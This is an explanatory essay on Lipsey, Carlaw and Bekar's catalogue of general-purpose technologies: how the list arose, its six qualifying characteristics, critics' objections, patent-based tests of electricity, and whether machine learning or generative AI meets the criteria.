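# Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's catalogue of general-purpose technologies, and its use as a reference class for AI

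## What is the catalogue, and how does a technology qualify for it?

A general-purpose technology (GPT) is one that people use widely across an economy, that keeps improving, and that enables many further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. The abbreviation is older than GPT language models and unrelated to them.

Many writers now call AI a general-purpose technology (GPT) and look to earlier GPTs for clues about how fast it will spread and how it will affect output. They are using the earlier GPTs as a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one, which only works if someone can say which cases belong. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar drew up a much-copied list of about two dozen technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, that they believed had transformed economies. In *General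 Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018), Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey set out six characteristics for recognising such a technology and answered their critics.

### Where the idea came from

Economists who modelled growth long treated technology as a single number. In the simplest version, GDP = A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is technology. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they calculate how much growth the measured inputs explain and attribute the rest, called total factor productivity (TFP), to A. Economic historians, meanwhile, were writing about individual technologies such as the heavy plough and the printing press, which a model with one number for technology could not represent separately.

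Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described GPTs in "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth?'", a paper that circulated in 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They wrote that a GPT serves a purpose general enough to be useful in many sectors, and that it opens opportunities there without providing finished solutions, so its users have to invent too. For example, a better engine makes it worth designing better machines to attach to it, and those machines make it worth improving the engine again.

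Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also thought that a GPT often supplies one generic function, which for the steam engine was rotary motion. Bekar and colleagues side with the historians who objected to this example. Early steam engines moved back and forth, and people had known for centuries how to turn that motion into rotation. One could equally say that the engine's real contribution was power that did not depend on location. Bekar and colleagues left generic function out of their own criteria, partly to avoid such arguments and partly because many lesser technologies also perform one.

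Lipsey and colleagues wrote the 2005 book to explain how the West came to its present living standards, as well as to classify technologies. They argued that technological revolutions had driven long-run growth over some 10,000 years. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book, thought it held at least two books, one about GPTs and one about the rise of the West, with little to connect them. Lipsey and colleagues themselves said that GPTs were not the driving force behind the Industrial Revolution, and that steam was a fairly minor factor in it. This matters when using the catalogue to make forecasts, because its compilers did not believe that every great economic turning point had a GPT behind it.

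### The list and its altered versions

Most people encounter the catalogue through second-hand copies, which differ. In an archived version of Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology*, an editor warned in a footnote that the page listed more than the stated "24 technologies" and that the source of the additions was unclear. The table there has since reached 26 rows, including money and AI. Another copy lists exactly 24 technologies, including money but not nanotechnology.

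In *The Coming Wave* (2023), a popular book about AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar describe history as a series of waves, each the worldwide spread of a generation of technology anchored in a new general-purpose technology (GPT). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. He and Bhaskar put AI and synthetic biology at the center of the next wave. For the past, they rely on "one major study" that counted 24 GPTs in all of human history. They date seven of these to the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, six to the period between 1700 and 1900, and seven to the last hundred years.

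The count of seven technologies before 1000 BCE is correct only if money is left out; with money there are eight. The three periods together contain 20 technologies, and the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing, which fall in the gap between 1000 BCE and 1700, bring the total to 23. The one remaining place, the 24th, is for a technology that had not yet arrived. Nanotechnology fits, since Bekar and colleagues still called it an emerging GPT in 2018. This evidence is indirect, but it strongly suggests that money was added later and that the original list, which did not include AI, ended with nanotechnology as a forecast.

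The table below gives the list on that reading. The dates and the division into products, processes and forms of organisation follow Wikipedia's version.

| Period | Products | Processes | Forms of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1000 BC | Wheel (4000–3000 BC); bronze (2800 BC); iron (1200 BC) | Domestication of plants (9000–8000 BC); domestication of animals (8500–7500 BC); smelting of ore (8000–7000 BC); writing (3400–3200 BC) | |
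| Middle Ages to 16th century | Water wheel (early Middle Ages); three-masted sailing ship (15th century) | Printing (16th century) | |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine (late 18th); railways (mid 19th); iron steamship (mid 19th); internal combustion engine (late 19th); electricity (late 19th) | | Factory system (late 18th) |
| 20th century | Automobile; airplane; computer; internet | Biotechnology | Mass production; lean production |
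| 21st century (prospective) | Nanotechnology | | |

The catalogue can include the factory system and lean production alongside bronze because Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar define technology as "the set of ideas specifying all activities that create economic value". By this definition, technology is knowledge, which is then embodied in machines, skills, firms and institutions. "Bronze" is shorthand for knowing how to make and use bronze, and knowing how to lay out a factory is the same sort of knowledge. Critics still dispute some of the entries.

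The catalogue also excludes spoken language, clothing, fire, coil pottery and edged tools. These are older than anything in the table, and Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar treated them as foundations for the 24 GPTs rather than as GPTs themselves. Suleyman and Bhaskar, however, call language a GPT. They define GPTs as technologies that "enable seismic advances in what human beings can do", which would include nearly anything momentous. So when they place AI alongside the 24, they use a looser definition than the one used to select the 24.

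### From four conditions to six characteristics

In their 2005 book, Lipsey and colleagues defined a GPT as a single technology, recognisable as such over its whole lifetime, that starts with much scope for improvement, eventually comes into wide use, has many uses, and has many spillover effects. They count any new use the technology opens up elsewhere as a spillover, whether or not the user pays. Mokyr gives the example of electric power, which customers pay for but which also makes whole families of other techniques possible.

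By 2018 the four conditions had become six characteristics, and the central idea was technological complementarity. This occurs when one party changes its own technology and thereby makes other people's technologies more valuable or new inventions possible for them. Bekar and colleagues hold that a GPT has all six of the following characteristics.

1. It develops together with a cluster of technologies that define and support it, and help runs in every direction within the cluster. Engineers use computers to design and make new chips, and the chips then extend what computers and other digital devices can do.
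2. It enables technologies outside that cluster, many of them impossible or uneconomic without it. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.
3. The technologies connected with it typically include some that transform the economy, and very often politics and society too. Modern information technology enabled social media, which are changing how people conduct politics.
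4. It has no close substitutes. For many or most of its applications no other combination of technologies would do, and without it the whole system would stop working. (Economists call this second property "Leontief", after a production function in which one input cannot stand in for another.) Electricity is again the example.
5. It has a wide array of applications. These may be many different uses, as with electricity, or a single generic use that much of the economy needs, as with railways.
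6. It starts out crude, often with a narrow range of uses, and grows in complexity. In 1950 the electronic computer plainly fell short of being a GPT. By 1990 it plainly qualified, and people can argue about when in between the change came.

The second and third headings overlap, as Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar admit. The second covers the more immediate and mundane inventions and the third covers the more distant and dramatic ones, but some cases could go under either. They keep the two separate because a technology can have many entries under the second and none under the third, in which case it is not a GPT.

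None of the six criteria concerns effects on economy-wide output or productivity. The authors left these out on purpose, so that one can ask whether GPTs have such effects. One result is that lasers qualify. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them, and Bekar and colleagues state that they meet the criteria, but they are not among the 24 technologies in the catalogue. The catalogue and the criteria therefore give slightly different sets, and anyone using GPTs as a reference class has to decide which of the two defines it.

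Many technologies have the potential to acquire these characteristics but never do. Whether one does depends partly on the technology itself and partly on how strongly it interacts with the other technologies of its day. It also has to become efficient enough for people to adopt it throughout the economy. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar thought hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential, but nobody had made them efficient enough. Observers in the 1990s saw early that biotechnology and nanotechnology might become GPTs, but the computer and the internet, which their inventors often meant for specific purposes, took people by surprise.

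### Many uses, or wide use?

The 2005 definition required "many uses", yet the catalogue included ships, which do one job, moving things from one place to another. According to Mokyr, the book justified this by arguing that ships can carry almost anything and so complement nearly every other technique. This stretches the meaning of "many uses". In 2018 the authors addressed the problem by writing two definitions that differ in one phrase. Both describe a single technology, or a closely related group of technologies, that evolves in efficiency and range of use and that complements many downstream sectors, where its uses set off a cascade of further inventions. The narrow definition also requires the technology to have many uses across most of the economy, while the broad one requires only that it be widely used across most of the economy, even if it does a single job.

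Several technologies in the catalogue qualify only because of that phrase. Bekar and colleagues name the movable-type printing press, the three-masted ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the airplane as technologies that meet only the broad definition. The same would have to be true of the iron steamship, bringing the total to six of the 24.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar prefer the broad version because they think that if a group of technologies shares all six characteristics, it is more fruitful to study the whole group than to divide it by how many uses each one has. This is a fair argument for someone building models of growth, but a weaker one for a forecaster, who might have good reason to think that a technology with many uses will spread differently from one with a single use.

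Scholars also disagree about how long the list should be. Some recognise only two or three GPTs since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with more hesitation, information technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought every period had "a handful". Bekar and colleagues prefer a longer list, mainly because they want to study how GPTs affect one another. Steam competed with the water wheel, and electricity with steam. Biotechnology today relies on computers, which rely on electricity. These interactions would not be visible in a list with at most one GPT per era. Bekar and colleagues add that researchers have already applied the concept usefully to the water wheel, the internal combustion engine and the internet, and they see no reason to rule out such uses in advance.

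### Principles are not technologies

The catalogue excludes general-purpose principles, which are ideas that people use in developing many technologies but that are not themselves technologies. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar put calculus and Greek mechanics in this class, although both helped people to develop an enormous range of valuable technologies. Knowing how to make a lever is a technology, for example, but the mechanical advantage that the lever exploits is a principle. Mokyr mentions thermodynamics and Galilean mechanics as further principles. He notes that the authors would also count mechanisation as one, but thinks reasonable people could disagree.

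Biotechnology shows how a principle becomes a GPT. The principle was an understanding of the genetic code, which on its own produced nothing anyone could sell. Researchers then found enzymes that recognise a particular sequence in DNA and cut it there. They learned to sort the resulting fragments into uniform groups, and then to join fragments into recombinant DNA. Bekar and colleagues argue that biotechnology became a GPT, a process for making many different products, only after these inventions. They think it is a mistake to single out any one step as the GPT.

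### The easy case: electricity

To show that a technology is a general-purpose technology (GPT), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar give historical evidence for each of the six characteristics. Electricity, which they consider one of the most pervasive GPTs, is easy to classify this way.

The cluster of technologies supporting electricity includes the dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter, the transformer, transmission lines, and the steam and hydroelectric plants that drive the generators. None of these was the single critical invention. Bekar and colleagues concede that their 2005 book put too much weight on the practical dynamo of 1867. They now describe the general-purpose technology as the whole evolving body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current.

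Electricity's effects are easiest to see in factories. In a steam-powered plant, one central shaft drove all the machines, so those that needed the most power had to stand near it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange them in the order of the work. This layout, together with machine tools that could cut pre-hardened steel, prepared the way for Henry Ford's assembly line. At home, electricity brought refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines, some wholly new and others motorised versions of devices people had worked by hand or foot.

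To show that electricity transformed society, the authors follow its chain of effects further. The assembly line mass-produced the family car, the car helped to create the suburb, and the suburb changed where people lived. Electricity also runs the computers behind social media. It is unclear how much of this to credit to electricity, since mass production, the automobile, the computer and the internet have their own entries in the catalogue. The chain is real, but the same suburb can count as evidence for electricity, mass production and the automobile.

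Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar test for substitutes with a thought experiment in which electricity disappears and everyone uses the next best thing that present knowledge allows. Semaphore and fast mail could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer, the internet or the electron microscope. They suggest that the number of technologies lost without a substitute is a rough measure of how general-purpose electricity has become. To show how widely electricity is used, they point to what stops working in a city-wide power failure.

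Electricity was also crude at first. People had studied electricity and magnetism for at least 200 years before the telegraph put that knowledge to practical use early in the 19th century. Lighting, small motors and streetcars followed, and uses such as electroplating took decades to develop.

### The harder case: the three-masted sailing ship

Some readers have told the authors that the three-masted ship is no GPT at all, which is presumably why they chose it.

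Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar give a good account of the three-masted sailing ship's crude beginnings and the cluster of technologies that supported it. Shipbuilders had long known the square sail, the lateen sail (a triangular sail on a slanting yard) and the triangular foresail, and the breakthrough in rigging was to combine them. Builders also replaced overlapping hull planks with planks laid edge to edge and sealed with caulking. The Portuguese caravel of the 15th century was one immediate forerunner. The new ships coped better with rough seas and could tack against the wind, so voyages became longer and safer. Navigation aids, maps and marine insurance improved along with the ships over the 16th century.

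The inventions that the ship enabled differ in kind from those that electricity enabled. They were technically possible without the ship, as Bekar and colleagues grant, but uneconomic without large-scale ocean trade. Fishing towns became centres of shipbuilding and banking. Joint-stock companies and marine insurance developed because merchants had to put large sums at risk for long periods. Marine insurance appears both among the technologies that supported the ship and among those it brought about. This does not defeat the case for the ship, since Bekar and colleagues expect influence to run both ways, but it does show how easily the same evidence can be placed under either heading.

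In Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's account, the sailing ship helped to start the line of research that led to the dynamo. When Columbus crossed the Atlantic, his navigators found that the angle between their compass needles and true north kept changing, which became a serious problem for ocean navigation. In 1600 William Gilbert published *De Magnete*, which proposed that the earth is a giant magnet and turned scattered observations of magnetism into a science.

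Nobody is likely to dispute that the ship transformed society. It made trade global for the first time and moved Europe's economic centre from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic coast. It also made European colonial rule possible across the Americas, Australia and parts of Africa and Asia, and carried enslaved people from West Africa to the colonies.

A sceptic should question the two remaining characteristics, the lack of a substitute and the range of uses. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar state that the ship had no substitute "in its trans-oceanic uses" until the iron steamship of the 19th century. This is clearly true of the Atlantic and the Pacific, but trade between Europe and the East also had an overland route, which they describe as a more costly alternative. On range of uses, they note that the ship served as freighter, passenger vessel, warship, mail carrier and platform for exploration.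 Their main argument, however, is that many sectors came to need sea transport for their inputs and outputs as trade became the main source of growth in the 16th and 17th centuries. That shows the ship was widely used, rather than that it had many different uses. It therefore qualifies under the broad definition but probably not under the narrow one, and they do not claim that it does.

### What the authors wrote about AI

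Bekar and colleagues (2018) name three emerging GPTs: biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotisation. They expected these three, all enabled by computers and electricity, to interact more and more. Robotisation is the nearest of them to AI, which the paper does not mention. In 2008 Lipsey spoke about the book's findings at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The event summary, ITIF's *Transformative Technologies in the Past, Present, and Future* (2008), records the view that the information technology revolution was driving a transformation then under way, but it does not mention AI either.

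Someone else therefore added AI to the circulating lists. Neither the 2005 catalogue nor the 2018 paper can be cited on whether AI qualifies, so anyone arguing for its inclusion has to assess it afresh against the six characteristics, as the authors did for the sailing ship.

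## Do the listed technologies form a sound class?

Testing AI against the six characteristics makes sense only if the technologies that already meet them belong in one class. Several economic historians doubt that they do, and one study of patents concluded that even electricity does not qualify as a general-purpose technology.

### Ships, screws and factories

In Mokyr's reading, a GPT is a technique that complements a lot of other techniques, and the reader has to decide how many is a lot. Screws go into almost every mechanical device, yet the catalogue lists ships but not screws. He asks why it includes the wheel and the engine but leaves out the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever.

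He also thinks the book mixes up two kinds of technology. Some, such as electric power and microprocessors, are inputs that manufacturers use to make many other goods. Others, such as ships and printing presses, each provide one product, transport or printed matter, which has many uses.

The broad definition that Bekar and colleagues adopted in 2018 requires only wide use, so the list is consistent even though it includes two kinds of technology. Manufacturers who switched to electric motors had to rearrange their factories to get the full benefit, while merchants could send goods on better ships without changing how anyone made them. A forecaster who averages over both kinds may be mixing two patterns of adoption.

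Bekar and colleagues answer that one could list all the uses of screws and show that screws have close enough substitutes, though they do not draw up the list. Nails, rivets and glue can replace many of the screws that hold things together, but the long screw that moves a lathe's cutting tool is harder to replace. They also cannot dismiss the lever as a mere principle, because they call knowing how to make one a technology.

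Mokyr finds "factory production" a bit too vague and asks whether it is a technique at all. The book's definition of technology as knowledge allows it. But Bekar and colleagues also cite the limited liability corporation as an organisational form that embodies technological knowledge, and the catalogue omits it even though firms in most industries use it. Mokyr does not reject the book over such squabbles, which he calls inevitable, and he often finds its categories helpful.

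### The cotton gin and the felt-tipped pen

The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that generality and importance go together, in 2011 criticisms that Bekar and colleagues quote and answer. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, had a single purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity. The felt-tipped pen is general-purpose but only slightly better than what came before it.

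Bekar and colleagues reply to the cotton gin example that nothing in GPT theory stops other technologies from having some of the same effects. This defends the definition well, but it makes the class less useful for forecasting, because we can infer less about a technology's effects from its membership in the class if technologies outside the class can have them too.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar rule out the pen because it has many close substitutes, which relies heavily on their fourth characteristic. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject that characteristic. They argue that almost every technology called a GPT has substitutes, even if imperfect ones, and point out that the gas and electricity industries competed hard for household customers in the 1930s.

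Bekar and colleagues could answer that gas heats a house but cannot run a radio, and that they only require a GPT to lack close substitutes in many or most uses. Their own examples of competition between GPTs, steam against the water wheel and electricity against steam, are harder to reconcile with this requirement, because technologies can hardly compete unless they share some uses. "No close substitutes" therefore has to mean something like "nothing nearly as good, for most uses, at the time", and people will disagree about which technologies qualify.

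Bekar and colleagues accept that being a GPT is a matter of degree, so some technologies will always narrowly fail to qualify. They point out that economists divide other continua too. Economists distinguish capital-intensive from labour-intensive industries, and monopolies from oligopolies and competitive markets, although nobody can say how a market with twenty firms differs from one with twenty-one.

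The comparison with markets is fair, but it also shows that GPTs lack a clearly distinctive effect. Economists keep the category of monopoly because a monopolist sets prices differently from a firm with hundreds of rivals. The corresponding claim for GPTs is that they renew growth by opening up new things to invent. Bekar and colleagues make this claim, but they add that other important technologies can have similar effects.

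### Do steam, electricity and computing belong together?

Field also asked whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to put in one category. Bekar and colleagues reply that the right level of abstraction depends on the question. Business-school economists study the inner workings of firms, while macroeconomists treat all production as a single sector, and neither group is wrong. The three technologies share the six characteristics, and grouping them has helped economists model growth.

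A forecaster wants to know whether the listed technologies share traits beyond those used to select them, such as how fast they spread. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* notes that the literature has concentrated on what GPTs have in common, although each provides a distinct benefit. Steam was a new source of power, for instance, and the internet made communication easier.

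Even steam may not be a single technology. Nuvolari (2019), in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, divides its history from 1700 to 1850 into two periods. In the first, Thomas Newcomen and James Watt established the low-pressure engine. In the second, which began in the early 19th century, engineers started to work with high-pressure steam. The two engines looked much alike, but the engineers' knowledge and methods changed, and many engineers resisted the idea of high pressure. Engineers in mining, manufacturing and shipping then developed their engines partly independently, and improvements made for one use often did not carry over to another.

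Deciding when a changing technology has become a new one is a serious problem for Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar in particular, because they define technology as knowledge and required a general-purpose technology to be a single technology, recognisable over its whole lifetime. Bekar and colleagues allow for change, and note that the computer of 1945 was very different from that of 1950, but they give no rule for how much change makes a technology a new one.

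Forecasters need such a rule to know what date to measure from. Nuvolari notes that some economists seem to count only the Corliss engine, an American design patented in 1849, as the general-purpose technology. Starting with Newcomen's engine instead adds more than a century to the time steam took to transform industry.

### The patent test of electricity

In *Was electricity a general purpose technology?* (2004), the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to try to settle whether electricity qualifies. They looked at which patents from 1976 to 2002 cited patents that publicly traded American companies had obtained in the 1920s. A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so an invention cited by patents in many different fields was presumably useful in many fields.

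The usual measure of this is the generality index, which Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, define as

G = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

where sⱼ is the share of a patent's citations that come from technology class j. If all ten citations to a patent come from one class, G is 0. If five come from each of two classes, G is 0.5, and if each comes from a different class, G is 0.9.

Moser and Nicholas compared electrical patents with chemical, mechanical and other patents. The electrical patents were unusually original, because they rarely cited earlier patents. But they scored lower on generality, received fewer citations each, and stopped being cited sooner. Chemical patents were more general. Moser and Nicholas concluded that the evidence contradicted the hypothesis that electricity was a GPT.

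Bekar and colleagues reply that patent citations miss most of electricity's effects. Someone who patents a vacuum cleaner or a television does not cite electricity as a necessary condition, and people cite a technology less as it becomes more common. Much of the redesign of factories around electric motors was never patented. The sample also left out computers and communications, two of electricity's largest applications, for lack of data.

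Bekar and colleagues also object to how Moser and Nicholas sorted patents. One of the most general inventions in the study was an electrical contact that used a silver-copper alloy to resist heat and arcing. Moser and Nicholas stressed the chemical discovery behind it, but Bekar and colleagues consider any electrical contact part of the electricity cluster, whatever it is made of.

Hall and Trajtenberg found that the American patent office splits what is essentially one large chemistry class into many, so the index can count one chemist's citation of another as a link between fields. Chemical patents also rank as the most general under the international classification, which divides patents differently, so the splitting cannot fully explain their high ranking.

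They also point out that the index is too low for patents with few citations. Suppose that ten classes are equally likely to cite a patent, so that its true score is 0.9. If it receives only two citations, its score will be 0.5 if they come from different classes and 0 if they come from the same class, for an average of 0.45. Multiplying the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, removes the bias. Since electrical patents received fewer citations, an uncorrected index would make them look less general than they were.

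Patent data can give more sensible answers when researchers combine several measures. Hall and Trajtenberg started with the 780 most cited American patents granted between 1967 and 1999. They kept those that ranked in the top fifth for generality, for the generality of the patents citing them, and for growth in their patent class. Of the 20 that remained, 18 concerned information and communication technology.

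Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, used patents from electricity's own period, 1860 to 1930, instead of later citations. Because a single patent can claim several kinds of component, these records show which technologies inventors were combining. Electrical and electronic inventions grew from about 1% of American patents in the mid-19th century to almost 10% in 1930. Petralia found that electricity did meet the criteria for a GPT.

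On balance, Moser and Nicholas's study is better evidence that their measure is flawed than that electricity wasn't a general-purpose technology. But economists can say this with confidence only because they already knew how important electricity was. If a new technology did badly on the same test, nobody could be sure whether the test was flawed or the technology wasn't general-purpose.

### Can a technology fail the test?

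Bekar and colleagues go further and argue that no study of this kind could have shown that electricity is not a GPT. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which finding an angel would prove that angels exist, but failing to find one proves nothing, because you may have looked in the wrong place. Likewise, historians can prove that a technology is a GPT by documenting all six characteristics, but if they cannot find one of the six, further research might still find it. The claim can be refuted only if it is narrow enough to check fully, as in "there is a visible angel in this room". They think one could refute the claim that the felt-tipped pen is a GPT, since one can list everything people do with it.

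This is only partly right. "Angels exist" is a claim about the whole universe, whereas "electricity is a GPT" is about one named technology. Some of the six characteristics are, like the existence of angels, impossible to disprove, since a historian can always hope to find one more invention that the technology made possible. But the claim that electricity has no close substitutes could be disproved by finding good replacements for most of its uses, while no search can prove that nothing could replace it. So by this reasoning, nobody can conclusively prove that a technology is a GPT either.

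The claim that a technology is a GPT is much easier to refute if it includes a date. Bekar and colleagues themselves refute one such claim when they say that the electronic computer was clearly not a GPT in 1950. They also concede that a claim becomes "dubious" if historians cannot find evidence for all six characteristics, which is a more practical standard than proof.

If candidates can never fail, a forecaster loses the most useful part of the record, which is how many earlier technologies looked as promising as the new one at the same stage and how many of those came to nothing. The catalogue lacks this information because it consists almost entirely of successes that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar picked with hindsight. They picked them partly for having transformed economies, which is the third characteristic, so it would be circular to argue that a new GPT will transform the economy because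 all the earlier ones did.

The argument about angels implies that no amount of waiting would justify removing nanotechnology, which appears to be the catalogue's only forecast, from the list. A forecaster would do better to set a deadline, such as wide use across most of the American economy by 2040, and count the forecast as wrong if nanotechnology misses it.

### Three GPTs or two dozen?

Scholars who recognise only two or three GPTs avoid many of the doubtful cases. In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), for example, Jovanovic and Rousseau studied how the American economy reacted to electricity and information technology, which they called perhaps the two most important GPTs so far.

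*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) responded to an earlier list by Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw (1998), which already ran from the water wheel to lasers and the internet. David and Wright worried that "the concept may be getting out of hand" and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested a hierarchy instead. For American factories of the 1920s, they treated the electric dynamo as the higher-order GPT, and the moving assembly line, automated materials handling and continuous chemical processing as subordinate to it. Nuvolari shares their worry, and suspects that a framework that keeps producing new GPTs cannot be used to identify the developments that really drove growth.

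Bekar and colleagues want the longer list so they can study how GPTs interact, but they consider Mokyr's category of "macro-inventions" too broad for their purposes because it includes spectacles, the hot-air balloon and the bicycle.

A growth theorist who wants to study how technologies interact has good reason to include more of them, but those interactions mean that a forecaster can't treat the entries as independent cases. Railways and the iron steamship ran on steam, the automobile and the airplane on the internal combustion engine, and the computer and the internet on electricity. Together with their three sources of power, these make nine entries in three families. Counting all nine separately gives too much weight to three histories, but counting each family once leaves very few cases to predict from.

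## Does AI meet the six criteria?

Economists were calling AI a general-purpose technology well before chatbots became popular. Trajtenberg (2017), in *AI as the next GPT*, presumed that AI could become one without arguing the point. Economists who later tested the idea reached different conclusions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, judged generative AI by three broad criteria and found the case compelling. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, tested AI on five criteria and concluded that it is a large technical system instead. Neither team considered all six characteristics, so the assessment below is new, though it uses evidence from both.

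### Which technology is the candidate?

"AI" can mean machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It can also mean, more narrowly, generative AI, the branch of machine learning that produces text, images, code and other content. One could also treat AI as the latest stage of the computer instead of listing it separately.

The catalogue lists the internet separately from the computer, although the internet consists of computers exchanging data. This is a precedent for giving AI its own entry. But Bekar and colleagues treat chips as part of the computer's cluster, which is a precedent for grouping AI with the computer.

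Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar define technology as knowledge, so AI deserves its own entry if it requires knowledge that computing did not already supply. It does, because a person can know how to build and program computers without knowing how to train a program on data. Vannuccini and Prytkova list four things that every AI system needs: algorithms, computing power, data, and a "domain structure", meaning the problem and the actions available to the system.

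Baily and colleagues limit themselves to generative AI, partly because "AI" covers too many things to discuss together. A broader category fits the catalogue better. Bekar and colleagues count biotechnology as the GPT, rather than recombinant DNA alone, and by the same reasoning the entry here should be machine learning, with generative AI as its latest stage. This choice affects the result because older uses of machine learning, such as product recommendations, then count as evidence.

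### Earlier tests

Most tests for GPTs rely on hindsight, so they can't help a manager decide what to invest in now. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, therefore compared emerging technologies using online job postings, which have the advantage of showing which employers want to use a technology. They also checked their approach against the usual patent methods. They found that a cluster of machine learning and related data science was "relatively likely" to be a GPT. This is only a comparison, however, and a technology can be more likely than its rivals to be a GPT without being one.

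DeSantis's (2024) Temple University dissertation, *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, traced the spread of AI and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), mainly between 2000 and 2020. DeSantis looked for the rapid growth and worldwide spread of startups, corporate investment, patents, research papers and national AI strategies. DeSantis found growth on every measure and concluded that AI is a GPT.

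This is weak evidence. Several of the curves are running totals, and a running total of patents or papers cannot fall. The measures also reflect investment in AI and expectations of it more than its use. DeSantis mentions nuclear power as a technology that disappointed because it lacked generality, yet in the 1950s it would probably have done well on papers, patents and national programmes. DeSantis does acknowledge that AI's growth might soon peak.

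Baily and colleagues, of the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, paid more attention to use. They asked whether generative AI is widely adopted, whether it leads to further innovations, and whether the core technology keeps improving. They contrasted the light bulb, which raised output per hour until everyone had one, with the dynamo, which led factory owners to redesign their plants. They thought generative AI most clearly met the criterion of continual improvement, and that wide adoption was the hardest to show.

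Baily, Byrne and colleagues were more guarded in an updated version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026). They wrote of "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a GPT, even though their newer figures showed more people using it.

### The supporting cluster and the inventions AI enables

AI clearly develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. Nvidia first designed its graphics chips to process images, but they also suited neural networks, which need huge numbers of identical calculations. In 2017 Nvidia began adding circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network, and from 2022 it optimised its designs for generative AI. According to Baily and colleagues, an Nvidia chip from 2007 cost about $1,160 for each trillion calculations per second, and one from 2024 cost about $20. AI also helps improve the technologies that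 support it, since engineers use AI to optimise data-centre networks and developers use some models to generate training data for others.

Vannuccini and Prytkova count this interdependence against classifying AI as a GPT. In their account, a GPT is a single component whose makers and users spur each other to innovate, while AI advances through chips, data and algorithms together, and different users want different improvements in each. Carmakers want chips that use less energy, for example, while drug companies want medical data and algorithms they can explain. Vannuccini and Prytkova describe AI well, but they compare it with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. Bekar and colleagues expect the technologies in a GPT's cluster to help one another, so by their criteria the same evidence counts towards classifying AI as a GPT.

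AI also has to enable inventions outside its own cluster. It does, though there are fewer examples than a count of AI products would suggest. ChatGPT, coding assistants and custom chatbots, which Baily and colleagues cite as knock-on innovations, are arguably parts of AI, in the way that an electrical transformer is part of electricity supply. Robots are a better example, because they existed before modern AI and can now use it to turn camera images and sensor readings into movements. Driverless cars are another, and Vannuccini and Prytkova accept them as a case of AI creating a new activity.

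### Has AI transformed anything yet?

If the candidate is machine learning, it could be credited with some large changes. Long before ChatGPT, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Netflix used it to match people with products and content, and these companies changed how people shop, find information and follow politics. But the computer and the internet could be credited with the same changes. The same kind of overlap makes it harder to credit electricity with the suburb.

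The evidence for generative AI alone is thinner. Baily and colleagues cite research showing that demand for computer programmers grew noticeably more slowly after ChatGPT's release, and a poll in which 64% of teenagers said they had used a chatbot. These are real changes, but only to one occupation and one habit. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. This does not disqualify AI, because productivity is not one of the six characteristics, but it suggests that few firms had yet changed much about how they work.

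Machine learning as a whole therefore meets the six criteria, if we apply them as generously as Bekar and colleagues did when they partly credited electricity for social media. Generative AI alone would not yet meet them.

### What would be lost without AI?

Vannuccini and Prytkova think AI fails the requirement that a GPT have no close substitutes. They argue that people or older software can do most of what AI does, and that the industries that use AI would survive without it. A firm could, for example, go back to analysing its business without AI. They wrote before ChatGPT, but people can also write letters, summarise reports and answer customers, so the objection is still plausible.

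The requirement is that nothing else can do the GPT's job and that the whole system stops working without it. One can test machine learning the way Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar tested electricity, by imagining the world without it.

Some users would get by fairly well without AI. In field tests that Baily and colleagues cite, call-centre workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers completed tasks almost 56% faster with the coding tool GitHub Copilot. These gains are valuable, but they show that people could do the work unaided. The call centre could make up for losing its assistant by hiring about one more worker for every seven it had. Losing newer tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code would be a larger loss, because programmers hand over whole tasks to them.

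Other uses would become uneconomic. Suppose a website makes a billion personal recommendations a day, and a person would need one minute for each. Replacing the software would take about two million people working eight-hour days, so the site would show everyone the same best-sellers instead. Similarly, nobody would have paid a researcher to answer many of the questions people ask chatbots.

Uses that would be impossible without AI are harder to find. Researchers have used machine learning to adjust the magnets that hold the hot plasma inside a fusion reactor. No one could do this by hand, but engineers already had conventional control software for it. Many more products would be impossible without electricity, because nothing else could power them.

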